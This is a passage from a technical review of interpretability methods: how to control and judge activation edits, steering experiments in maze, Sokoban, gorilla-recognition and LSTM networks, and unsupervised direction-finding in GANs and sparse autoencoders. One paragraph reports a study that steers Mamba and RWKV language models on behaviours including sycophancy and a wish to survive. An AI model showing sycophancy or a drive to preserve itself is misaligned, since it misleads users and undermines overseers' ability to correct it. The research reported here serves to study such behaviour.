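Almost any large enough change to a network's activations changes its output, so researchers need to compare an edit with several random vectors of the same length, added at the same place. One random vector isn't enough, because it might happen to overlap with a direction that matters. Researchers also need to check unrelated features. For example, an edit meant to make a verb plural shouldn't make the other words less predictable, and a direction for another feature, such as tense, shouldn't make the verb plural.

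A third check is whether a real input could have produced the changed state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of edit often produce states outside the natural range, and mentions experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. Some of these departures are harmless, but others activate pathways that stay inactive on natural inputs.

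*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates the problem with a network of three hidden units. An input x gives the units the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x. For x = 1, the state is (1, 0, 1). Replacing its component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the component from the state for x = 5 adds (2, 2, 0). The state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. The first unit has no effect on the output, so the edit worked by switching on the second unit, which is 0 for every real input. The result makes v appear to be the direction that carries x, even though the output for real inputs comes entirely from the third unit.

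Checking the edit's size would miss this, because the edit is only half as long as the natural difference between the two states, (4, 0, 4). A better test is to remove the part of v that doesn't affect the output and repeat the swap. Here, that leaves only the second unit, which is 0 in both states, so the effect disappears.

One can also compare editing a single direction with swapping the whole state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a language model in which swapping one direction in a layer reduced the gap between the scores for the right and wrong answers by 46.7%, while swapping the entire layer changed it by only 8%. Unless the rest of the layer normally cancels that direction's effect, the edit produced an effect that natural inputs do not. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Wu and colleagues dispute that such cases are common in practice.

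### Subtracting the cheese from a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a CNN with 15 convolutional layers that takes an image of a maze as input and chooses the next move. Other researchers had trained it by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between them, it reached the cheese 71% of the time.

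They edited a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels on a 16 by 16 grid. To get the "cheese vector" for a maze, they ran the network on two pictures of it, one with the cheese and one without, both with the agent at its starting square. The vector is the difference:

v = a(maze with cheese) − a(maze without cheese).

They then subtracted v from the activations at every square the agent might occupy. At the starting square, the result is exactly a(maze without cheese), so the edit must have the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. The other squares are the real test, because v comes from a picture with the agent somewhere else.

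Mini and colleagues measured the effect at the squares where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. Over 100 mazes, subtracting v made the network much less likely to move towards the cheese, but adding v did not make it more likely to. Adding a second vector, from a pair of mazes that differed in how high the reachable top-right corner was, drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Changing the strength of either edit made little difference. Using both successful edits at once produced both effects, which is some evidence that they do not interfere.

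These failures count against a simple linear account, in which equal steps in opposite directions should have opposite effects. One possible explanation is that the later layers already respond as strongly as they can to cheese in the picture. Adding v also produces a state that may not arise from any maze.

The experiment also does not show that one vector works for every input, because each maze has its own cheese vector. The vector has a value for every grid position, so it encodes where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues report that a vector from one maze can work in another, but this presumably requires the cheese to be in roughly the same place in both.

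In their most carefully controlled experiment, they took 11 channels that seemed, by eye, to track the cheese and replaced their values with values from another maze. The most probable move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Both edits insert values that the channels take in real mazes, so the gap between the two figures is good evidence that the network uses these channels to locate the cheese.

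Setting a single activation in one of these channels to 5.5 could draw the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured the typical probability of each move along the direct path to the target. It was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese raised the probability further, so other parts of the network must also carry its location.

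### Sex and age in gorilla recognition

Networks that recognise individual animals can be used to test whether directions for a feature depend on training with labels for it. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied a network trained to tell gorillas apart using each gorilla's identity but not its sex or age. All the models they tested are versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer, so the study is only indirect evidence about CNNs. However, it has better controls than most work on CNNs.

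Linear probes reached an area under the curve of 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for age on gorillas excluded from both probe training and recognition training. The original DINOv3 already had a comparable direction for sex, so the recognition training did not create it.

Nolting and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the activations and let the network finish processing the picture. They compared the result with pictures of other gorillas and matched it to the most common identity among the five nearest. Adding a vector of length 16 switched 24% of the pictures from a match of the same sex to one of the opposite sex. Random directions did this in less than 4% of cases.

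They also measured how far each edited picture's final vector was from the nearest unedited one, and counted the edit as degraded if this distance exceeded the 99th percentile for ordinary pictures. Less than 1% of the edits for sex were degraded at length 16, but nearly all were at length 64, so the larger number of switches at length 64 means little. Edits along the age direction had a substantial effect only once many pictures were already degraded. Two directions that a probe reads about equally well can thus differ in how well they steer.

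The check applies only to the network's final vector, so it can detect an edit that ruins the output but not one that produces an ordinary output through a normally inactive pathway, as in the three-unit example.

### Correcting an LSTM's grammatical number

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues used their probes to correct the LSTM as well as to read it. They paused the LSTM just after the subject of a sentence, applied a probe to the hidden state and memory cell of each layer, and moved the activations a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error. For a linear probe with weights w, the gradient of the error with respect to the activations is always a multiple of w, so the step adds or subtracts a multiple of w whose size depends on the error. If the probe was already confident in the right answer, the activations hardly changed.

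They tested the correction on sentences with several words between subject and verb. They counted the LSTM as correct when it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

| Sentences | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1 | 85.4 |
| Nonsense versions | 70.7 | 75.6 |

The first row covers only 41 original sentences, so the increase from 32 correct to 35 is only three sentences. The nonsense versions, which keep the grammar but replace the content words at random, are better evidence because there were 369 of them. The number correct rose from 261 to 279.

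This experiment shows that changing the state along the probe's direction affects the model's prediction of a verb several words later. The probes' accuracy also stayed higher for the rest of the sentence, even on gates that Giulianelli and colleagues had not edited, so the LSTM carried the correction forward. Making the correction required the right answer, so this is not a practical way to improve a language model.

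They checked for side effects by comparing how well the LSTM predicted a small set of sentences with and without the edit, and found no strong differences. But they report no comparison with random vectors of the same length, which is an important omission when a result depends on a few sentences.

The direction for number also changes over the sentence. Probes trained at the subject did poorly on the words between the subject and the verb, while probes trained on one of those intermediate words worked well on the others. The LSTM seems to store number in one form at the subject and in another between the subject and the verb. A vector that corrects the state at the subject may therefore not correct it three words later.

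### Steering Mamba and RWKV

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests steering vectors in two newer recurrent language models, Mamba and RWKV. Like an LSTM, these models process text with a fixed amount of memory, but their simpler recurrence lets training handle many words in parallel.

They used multiple-choice questions about seven kinds of behaviour, including sycophancy, refusal and a wish to survive. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations at answers that showed it and subtracted the average at answers that did not. They multiplied this difference by a number, usually between −3 and 3, and added the result to the model's activations while it answered new questions.

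Steering had modest effects. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. It had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal in either model. The larger RWKV model also responded less than a comparable transformer, though more consistently. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because Paulo and colleagues report the largest effect found at any layer for each multiplier.

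Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because all information from earlier tokens passes through a compact state. They tested this by computing the same kind of difference from the state and adding it to the state. This also worked, but combining the two edits had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. They suggest this is because changing the activations already changes the state. In one example, they added a vector for "use French" to RWKV's state once, just before its reply, and the model wrote a whole story in French.

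Later work intervenes on narrower parts of the state. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) looks for parts of Mamba's activations that vary strongly with the quantity controlling how much each new input changes the state, and uses them as targets for steering.

### Changing a plan in Sokoban

The most detailed experiments on adding directions in a recurrent network use Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planner, stored a plan of its future moves.

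The network has three layers that are both convolutional and recurrent. Each works like an LSTM but keeps a grid of memory cells, with 32 channels at each square of the 8 by 8 board. The network runs through its layers three times before every move.

Bush and colleagues trained probes for two features of each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each feature could also take the value "never", which made five possible values. A probe received only the 32 activations at the square, so it had 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares helped very little, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square at that square.

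To change the plan, they added the probe's weight vector for a chosen value, w, to the activations g at a chosen square:

g′ = g + w.

They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path. Without edits, it took the short one. They added the "never" vector to the squares of the short path at every step, and a direction vector to the first square of the long path until the agent stepped there. They did the same for a box's route in another 200 levels. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they also tried random vectors of similar length. The table gives averages over five sets of vectors, with standard deviations.

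| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 98.8 ± 0.0 |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 80.6 ± 2.4 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 ± 13.9 | 30.9 ± 25.8 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The probe vectors did much better on average, but the random vectors did surprisingly well on the agent's path. At layer 3, they succeeded in an average of 27.8% of levels with a standard deviation of 37.9, which is possible only if at least one of the five random sets succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. A plausible reason is that the agent has only two paths, so any disruption to the short one may make it take the long one. The result for the box's route at layer 3 is more convincing, because random vectors almost never worked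 there.

Bush and colleagues also varied the strength of the edits. Weak edits failed, and so did very strong ones. Editing more squares of the long route helped when the edits were weak but hurt when they were strong. The researchers suggest that strong edits push the activations outside their usual range.

Another experiment used 200 further levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The unedited agent failed all of them, but it could solve most of them if it was made to wait for a few steps before moving, which gave it more time to compute. Adding the vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let the agent solve such levels without the wait. This result is harder to explain as disruption, because spoiling the original plan would not be enough to complete the puzzle.

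At layer 2, editing the agent's path worked very well, but editing the box's route worked no better than random vectors. At layer 3, editing the box's route worked much better than editing the agent's path. The probes read both features about equally well at every layer, so their accuracy did not predict where an edit would work.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found an even larger gap between reading and steering. They trained a network of the same design and tested edits on difficult levels instead of specially built ones. They replaced plain addition with

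h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²,

where h is the activations, p is the probe's weight vector and α is the desired reading. This is the smallest change that raises the reading to α, and it changes nothing if the reading is already high enough. They also set the readings for the other directions to zero.

Taufeeque and colleagues' probe for box directions had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for rare classes, of 86.4 out of 100, and its edits produced the intended move 49.3% of the time. The probe for the agent's direction scored 72.3, but its edits worked only 7.1% of the time. These results differ from Bush's partly because Bush and colleagues offered the agent two workable routes, while Taufeeque and colleagues tried to force individual moves, some of which would have trapped a box. When Taufeeque and colleagues counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative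 directions worked, the success rate rose to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

### Effective vectors and natural ones

The low figure for the agent's direction might mean that the network barely uses that information, or that the probe found a poor vector for editing it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found evidence for the second explanation. They examined all 96 channels of the network's hidden state and identified 59 that represented planned movements, many of them each specific to one direction of movement. Editing the agent's channels directly worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits using the probe. For boxes, the success rates were 86.3% with the channels and 82.5% with the probe, a difference within the margin of error.

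A vector can therefore be effective even if the network doesn't normally use it, as long as it has a component that the later layers respond to. Suppose the network represents "push right" along a single channel, and a probe's direction has a cosine of 0.6 with that channel. Adding 10 units of the probe's direction raises the channel by 6, which may well be enough to change the move. It also changes the other channels by a vector of length 8, most of which may have no effect on this puzzle but an unwanted effect on the next.

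*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared steering vectors in language models with the natural changes in activations that occur when a model performs a different task. In the two cases studied, the vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change, and vectors of natural length had almost no effect. The cheese vector does better on this test because the way it is constructed gives it the same length as the natural change. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curved surface on which natural ones lie, rather than in a straight line.

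When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the share by 41.3%. The network evidently depends on the path channels in normal play, which adding information to them, even successfully, could not have shown.

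They also examined the weights that connect the channels. The filters between path channels extend a planned route one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. When an obstacle blocks a route, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps. Because these weights operate on every board without any edit, they provide the most direct evidence that the network itself writes and reads its plan along these directions. From this account, they predicted that multiplying the filters by 1.4 would help the network sustain longer routes. With that change, the agent solved a 40 by 40 level, although it had been trained only on 10 by 10 boards.

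## Directions found without labels

A probe returns a direction for whatever concept the researcher chooses, so its success is weak evidence about which features stand out in the network. Methods that don't use labels first compute a list of directions from the network's activations or weights, and a person then looks at what each one does. This tests whether people can name the directions that stand out mathematically, for example because the activations vary most along them. It can also find features that nobody thought to label.

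People still have to name the directions found without labels, and someone who looks through hundreds of them will probably find a few that seem meaningful by chance. The share of directions that people can name therefore matters, as does the share they can name when they inspect random directions in the same way.

### GANSpace and the directions of greatest variation

In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) applied principal component analysis (PCA) to GANs. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. For StyleGAN and its successor StyleGAN2, they drew a million random codes, computed the vector w for each, and ran PCA on these vectors. Adding a multiple of one of the resulting directions to w edits the picture.

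BigGAN has no learned W space, so they used a longer route:

1. Run random codes z through the generator's first linear layer and apply PCA to its activations.
2. Record the coordinate x of each sample along a given component.
3. Use linear regression to find the latent vector u that makes the sum of ‖ux − z‖² over the samples as small as possible.
4. Edit pictures by adding multiples of u to z.

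Härkönen and colleagues found that only the first 20 or so principal components made large changes to layout and viewpoint in all the generators they explored. In a generator of cats, they held the first eight coordinates fixed and randomised the other 504. The cat's pose and the camera angle stayed roughly the same, while its colouring and the background changed. Randomising only the first eight had the opposite effect. When they repeated the test with eight random directions, almost all the variation came from randomising the remaining directions, and randomising the chosen eight had almost no effect.

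The random control is of limited use because eight random directions out of 512 carry on average 1.6% of the variance, so randomising them would change little whatever they represented. In the face generator, the first 100 components carry 85% of the variance, so the first eight must carry at least 6.8%. A fairer control would use random directions with the same total variance as those eight components. But variance alone doesn't explain why the leading components changed pose but not colouring.

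Single components often mixed several features. The second component of the face generator changed both head rotation and gender, but adding it at only the first three layers gave a fairly pure rotation. Many of the best edits depend on such a choice of layers. With 512 components and 171 possible runs of consecutive layers among the generator's 18, there are 87,552 edits to choose from. Härkönen and colleagues used an interactive viewer to pick by hand the ones that matched earlier edits found with labels, which brings back some of the supervision that the method was meant to avoid. They don't report what an equally long search through random directions would have found.

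Some edits worked only on certain pictures. The "wrinkles" edit aged adults but had no significant effect on a child's face, and the make-up edits did little or nothing to male faces. Making a car sportier also moved it onto an open road. Härkönen and colleagues attribute these effects to the training photographs, much as Jahanian and colleagues did when fire engines would not change colour. In BigGAN, one component zoomed in for every class tested, but a direction that made pictures bluer could produce winter scenes for one class and night scenes for another.

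### SeFa and the weights of the first layer

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, found directions without generating any samples. Their method, SeFa, uses only the weights of the first affine map that acts on the latent code, y = Az + b. (In StyleGAN, the corresponding maps turn w into settings for each layer, and SeFa stacks their matrices into one.) Adding αn to the code, where n is a unit vector, gives

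y′ = A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn.

SeFa looks for the n that makes this change largest, which means maximising ‖An‖² = nᵀAᵀAn subject to nᵀn = 1. The standard way to handle the constraint is to introduce a multiplier λ and set the derivative of nᵀAᵀAn − λ(nᵀn − 1) to zero:

2AᵀAn − 2λn = 0, so AᵀAn = λn.

The solution must therefore be an eigenvector of AᵀA, a vector that the matrix only scales. For such a vector, ‖An‖² = nᵀ(λn) = λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The best direction at right angles to it is the eigenvector with the second largest eigenvalue, and so on.

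For example, let A have the rows (6, 8) and (4, −3). Then AᵀA has the rows (52, 36) and (36, 73). Its eigenvalues are 100 and 25, with eigenvectors n₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and n₂ = (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying by A gives An₁ = (10, 0) and An₂ = (0, 5). A step along n₁ therefore moves the activations twice as far as an equal step along n₂, so SeFa would list n₁ first.

With b = 0, adding 2n₁ to two different codes shifts their activations by the same amount, (20, 0). The code (1, 0) becomes (2.2, 1.6), and its activations go from (6, 4) to (26, 4). The code (0, 1) becomes (1.2, 2.6), and its activations go from (8, −3) to (28, −3). Shen and Zhou point out that the edit changes this layer's activations in the same way for every code. This follows from the algebra and is just as true of a random direction, so it isn't evidence that n₁ stands for a feature. The empirical finding is that the picture, which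 is produced after many nonlinear layers, also changes in a consistent way.

A large change at the first layer may not be meaningful either. If a ReLU follows the layer, doubling a channel's output and halving the weights applied to it would leave the generator's pictures the same but change the eigenvectors of AᵀA.

Given enough samples, GANSpace finds the same directions in BigGAN that SeFa would compute from the same layer. The coordinates of BigGAN's latent code are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so PCA on the first linear layer finds the eigenvectors of AAᵀ, and the regression maps them back to the eigenvectors of AᵀA, which are SeFa's directions. Härkönen and colleagues found that BigGAN's components were identical for the classes they compared. They have to be identical if the class only adds a constant at that layer. The algebra does not imply that a component will zoom in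 on both dogs and churches, so that had to be found by experiment. In StyleGAN the two methods differ, because PCA depends on how the vectors w are distributed and SeFa does not.

Shen and Zhou took SeFa's top 50 directions at each of three levels of layers in five generators, and asked ten annotators to count how many obviously changed the picture and how many were meaningful. The larger count is labelled "meaningful" in the paper, which is probably a mistake, since a direction can hardly have a clear meaning without an obvious effect. If the labels are swapped, 401 of the 750 directions had an obvious effect and 323 (43%) were meaningful. The meaningful share ranged from 18% for the bottom layers of the street-scene generator to 96% for the top layers of the church generator. Without the same count for random directions, one cannot tell how much of this result is due to SeFa.

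Shen and Zhou also compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN, which fits directions to labelled faces. In PGGAN, they moved 2,000 faces along each direction and measured the change in an attribute classifier's score.

| Change in the intended score | InterFaceGAN (labels) | SeFa (no labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Age | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Glasses | 0.24 | 0.09 |

SeFa did nearly as well on pose and gender. Its "glasses" direction had the same effects as its "gender" direction, including a rise of 0.55 in the gender score, so SeFa had evidently not found a direction for glasses. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses are too small a variation to satisfy SeFa's criterion. SeFa can therefore miss a feature even when a good direction for it exists.

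SeFa also misses some directions because the ones it finds are all at right angles to each other. It cannot find both the age and gender directions that InterFaceGAN found in PGGAN, since those two overlap. SeFa's gender direction raised the age score by 0.46, compared with 0.20 for InterFaceGAN's.

SeFa found directions for hair colour, hairstyle and brightness, for which attribute classifiers are hard to obtain. It also did somewhat better than GANSpace on StyleGAN faces. People judged that SeFa changed the intended attribute more adequately in 59% of comparisons, and the average change in the attribute score was 0.38 for SeFa and 0.33 for GANSpace.

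### Directions that a second network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, looked for directions with effects that are easy to distinguish. They kept the generator frozen and trained a set of K directions together with a second network, the reconstructor:

1. Draw a random code z, one of the K directions, and a signed distance ε between −6 and 6.
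2. Generate one picture from z and another from z moved by ε along the direction.
3. Have the reconstructor predict the direction and the distance from the two pictures.
4. Adjust both the reconstructor and the directions to reduce the errors.

If two directions both make hair darker, the reconstructor will confuse them, so training pushes them towards different effects. Voynov and Babenko had to fix the length of each direction at 1 because the vectors otherwise grew very long. They grew because a huge shift turns almost every code into the same picture, which the reconstructor recognises easily. Training the reconstructor to predict the distance of the shift prevents a similar shortcut, in which a direction collapses all pictures into one.

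Eleven assessors with a background in machine learning or computer vision rated the directions. For each direction, an assessor looked at ten random pictures as they moved along it and judged whether the effect was consistent and whether it changed a single, easily interpreted factor. A direction had to meet both criteria to pass. Voynov and Babenko also trained reconstructors for random directions and for the coordinate axes of the latent space, and the assessors rated those directions too.

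| | Digits | Anime faces | Faces (PGGAN) | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged interpretable: learned | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Judged interpretable: axes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Judged interpretable: random | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Reconstructor accuracy: learned | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Reconstructor accuracy: axes | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Reconstructor accuracy: random | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

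The learned directions were clearly better for digits and anime faces. For PGGAN's faces, they were no easier to interpret than random directions, and in BigGAN they were only slightly better than the coordinate axes. Without the comparison to random directions, a reader might have taken the 0.30 for PGGAN as evidence that the method had found interpretable directions there.

BigGAN's axes may do well because the smaller versions of the network split the code into pieces and feed each piece to a different layer, so each coordinate acts at only one level of detail. The assessors classed 83% of the interpretable axes as colour or texture, which fits this explanation.

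The table also shows that directions can be distinguishable without being interpretable. The reconstructor identified random directions in the anime generator 85% of the time, but the assessors found none of them interpretable. Interpretable directions can also lack variety. Of the random BigGAN directions judged interpretable, 84% changed the geometry, and all of these were versions of zooming. The learned directions were spread more evenly over geometry, colour and texture. The interpretability score doesn't measure this advantage, since a set of directions that all zoomed would get a perfect score.

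The number of interpretable directions found depends on how many directions (K) the researcher asks for, so it is not a count of the generator's features. For digits, Voynov and Babenko found 8 with K = 16, 30 with K = 64 and 59 with K = 128, some of them duplicates.

Their best evidence that a direction fits its name comes from a BigGAN direction that turns the background white and leaves the object alone. They made masks by labelling the white pixels as background, trained a segmentation network on these masks, and tested the network on real photographs. Its mean error per pixel was 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1, competitive with other methods that used the same amount of labelling. For this to work, the direction must have separated objects from backgrounds in a large share of the generated pictures, so the name does not depend on a few chosen examples.

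### Independent components

PCA makes the readings along different components uncorrelated, but uncorrelated readings can still depend on each other. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions along which the readings are as statistically independent as possible. In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) replaced PCA with ICA in GANSpace. In StyleGAN2, they judged that 100 independent components separated features better than principal components did, and they found directions for weight, brightness and background that PCA had missed. The improvement was much smaller in a second, lightweight GAN.

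They judged the separation by eye. For a numerical measure, they used the Fréchet distance between 1,000 generated pictures and the same pictures after random edits. For moderate edits in StyleGAN2, it was 25.26 with PCA, 25.48 with 20 independent components and 20.13 with 100. A lower distance means the edited pictures resemble the originals more closely, so an edit that did nothing would score best. The fall to 20.13 could therefore mean that the edits were cleaner or just weaker. In the lightweight GAN, the distances for PCA and ICA were almost the same.

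There is also a theoretical reason to expect only modest gains from ICA. It relies on the readings being non-Gaussian, because in a perfectly Gaussian cloud the principal components are already independent. Härkönen and colleagues found that StyleGAN2's principal coordinates had nearly Gaussian distributions, and that two coordinates shared at most 0.3 bits of information, compared with about 7 to 9 bits in each coordinate alone. And if age and gender are correlated in the generated faces, accurate readings of both cannot be independent, so neither ICA nor PCA can return both.

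### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curve detectors

In a layer with d units, PCA returns at most d directions. If the layer stores more features than that through superposition, PCA cannot list them all. A sparse autoencoder can, because it learns a larger dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and approximates each activation vector x by

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …,

where b is a fixed offset and the strengths fᵢ(x) are never negative. A small network computes the strengths from x. Training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty, usually the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant. The penalty makes most of the strengths zero for any one input, so each input gets a description in terms of a few directions.

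Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many directions as the input vector x had dimensions. Each x came from one grid position, and Gorton favoured positions with large activations so that the training data wouldn't be mostly empty background. To interpret a direction, Gorton looked at images from ten levels of activation, not only the images that activated it most.

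Curve detectors, units that respond to a curved edge at a particular orientation, were a natural test. Cammarata and colleagues had studied them in detail in 2020. The units left gaps between the orientations they covered. Gorton ran artificial curves of many orientations and radii through the network. Some of the autoencoder's directions behaved like the known units, and others responded to orientations that no unit covered. If the network represents these curves by mixtures of units, that would explain why a study of single units had missed them.

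The autoencoder also split up units with mixed responses, such as one that responded to curves at two very different orientations. The three directions that contributed most to this unit were a detector for each curve and a third for both together. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with heavier penalties. In these, the double-curve direction was weaker and the single-curve directions were stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that which features the method finds depends partly on the penalty the researcher chooses.

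Gorton presents these results as examples and does not argue that they show a general trend. The tests with artificial curves are good evidence that the new directions respond to the features they are named after. Testing whether later layers use these directions would require changing the activations along them.

Gorton also ran preliminary experiments on two later layers. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) studied five layers from the middle of the network. This version of the method keeps the 32 largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. InceptionV1's later layers contain parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Bozoukov found that directions for animals drew heavily on the branch with 5 by 5 filters, and directions for colours on a branch with 1 by 1 filters. Directions for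 animals in particular poses appeared in an earlier layer than directions for particular breeds of dog.

These are again examples, and the directions may be only modestly concentrated in branches. In one layer, the 5 by 5 branch accounted for 0.4 to 0.6 of the size of most animal-part directions, with 64 of the layer's 528 channels (12%). If Bozoukov's figure is a ratio of lengths, a random direction would score about 0.35 (the square root of 0.12), not far below the reported range. If it is a ratio of squared lengths, a random direction would score about 0.12, and the concentration is strong.

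### One continuous curve or many directions

Orientation is continuous, which suggests another explanation for the missing curve detectors. Suppose a curve at angle θ produces the activations (cos θ, sin θ), so that the curves form a circle in a plane. An autoencoder that describes each curve with a single direction has to place its directions around this circle. If a curve is δ degrees from a direction, the best approximation along that direction has a squared error of sin²δ. Keeping this error below 10% for every curve takes 10 directions, and keeping it below 1% takes 32. Larger dictionaries would thus keep revealing "missing" detectors, even though two coordinates describe the whole circle exactly.

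The two readings differ on what adding two directions means. If curves at 30 and 90 degrees are separate features, the sum of their directions should mean that both curves are present. If they are points on a circle, their sum points to 60 degrees, so a layer that reads only the circle's plane would treat it as a single strong curve at 60 degrees.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, give evidence for the continuous reading. Their method groups the dictionary's directions into blocks. The simplest version keeps the few blocks with the largest combined strength and sets the others to zero. It lets the coordinates inside each remaining block take any values, so a block of two directions could hold the entire circle. They report that the curve-detector units in InceptionV1 all read from one continuous family of activations. They also found additional Fourier modes,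 components that go through several cycles as the curve turns once. These would help later layers distinguish two curves from one, since a sum of two curves has a different mixture of modes from any single curve.

Fel and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data made by adding up points from known circles, spheres and other shapes. The blocks recovered 93–97% of the variance of each shape, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53% because it broke the shapes into pieces. The data were generated from the model of representation that the method assumes, so this result shows that the method works if the model is right. To test whether real networks fit the model, they measured how compactly each method could describe the activations of DINOv3, a vision transformer. Blocks gave more compact descriptions than single directions, and the concepts they recovered typically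 had two to four dimensions.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) connects the two descriptions. It reports curved structures, including ones for days and colours, that no single autoencoder direction captures, but projecting the activations onto the space spanned by a group of related directions recovered the structure well. The examples do not come from CNNs, but Gorton's curve directions could be a group of this kind. If so, each direction would still give a valid reading, because a dot product with the direction for 40 degrees is largest for curves near 40 degrees, but it would be a mistake to count the directions as separate features.

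### Can the scores replace a person?

Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder often report how accurately it reconstructs the activations, how few directions it uses for each input, and how close its directions are to orthogonal. None of these numbers measures whether a person can understand a direction. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they predict it in the image encoders DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP.

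Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a score from research on language models. A captioning model describes each patch of an image in words. A language model receives the captions and activation strengths for five images that strongly activate a direction, and proposes what the direction stands for. A language model then uses this explanation to predict the strengths for the patches of five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. A wrong name gives poor predictions on new images, so the score tests how well directions are named, which is the weakest step in most searches without labels. Chiaburu and colleagues also validated the score in a study with people.

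The established measures did not correlate with this score or with one another. A dictionary with a low reconstruction error may therefore be no easier to understand than one with a higher error. The test used transformers, but the same argument applies to CNNs. Sparse, nearly orthogonal directions may reconstruct the activations without having meanings that people recognise.

The score depends on descriptions of individual patches, so it suits features that occupy a definite part of the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that the usual practice of naming a feature from the images that activate it most strongly may fail when the feature isn't localised.

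*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes a method that learns two directions for each concept in a CNN, one for reading the concept from the activations and one for writing it into them. The paper applies the method to ResNet-18 and EfficientNet. The method replaces the autoencoder's ReLU with a sigmoid, which limits each reading to between 0 and 1, so the reading is closer to a judgement of whether the concept is present than to a measure of its strength.

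### Regions instead of directions

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* takes a more radical approach, looking for meaning in regions of activation space rather than in directions. A ReLU unit is either on or off, and the network computes a single affine map for all inputs that give the same pattern of on and off units. These patterns divide activation space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, r − 3), where r is the reading for smiling. Readings of 1 and 2 leave the unit off, but a reading of 4 turns it on. The later layers then treat the third case differently, even though the activations can point in the same direction in all three. A direction may therefore mean different things at different strengths.

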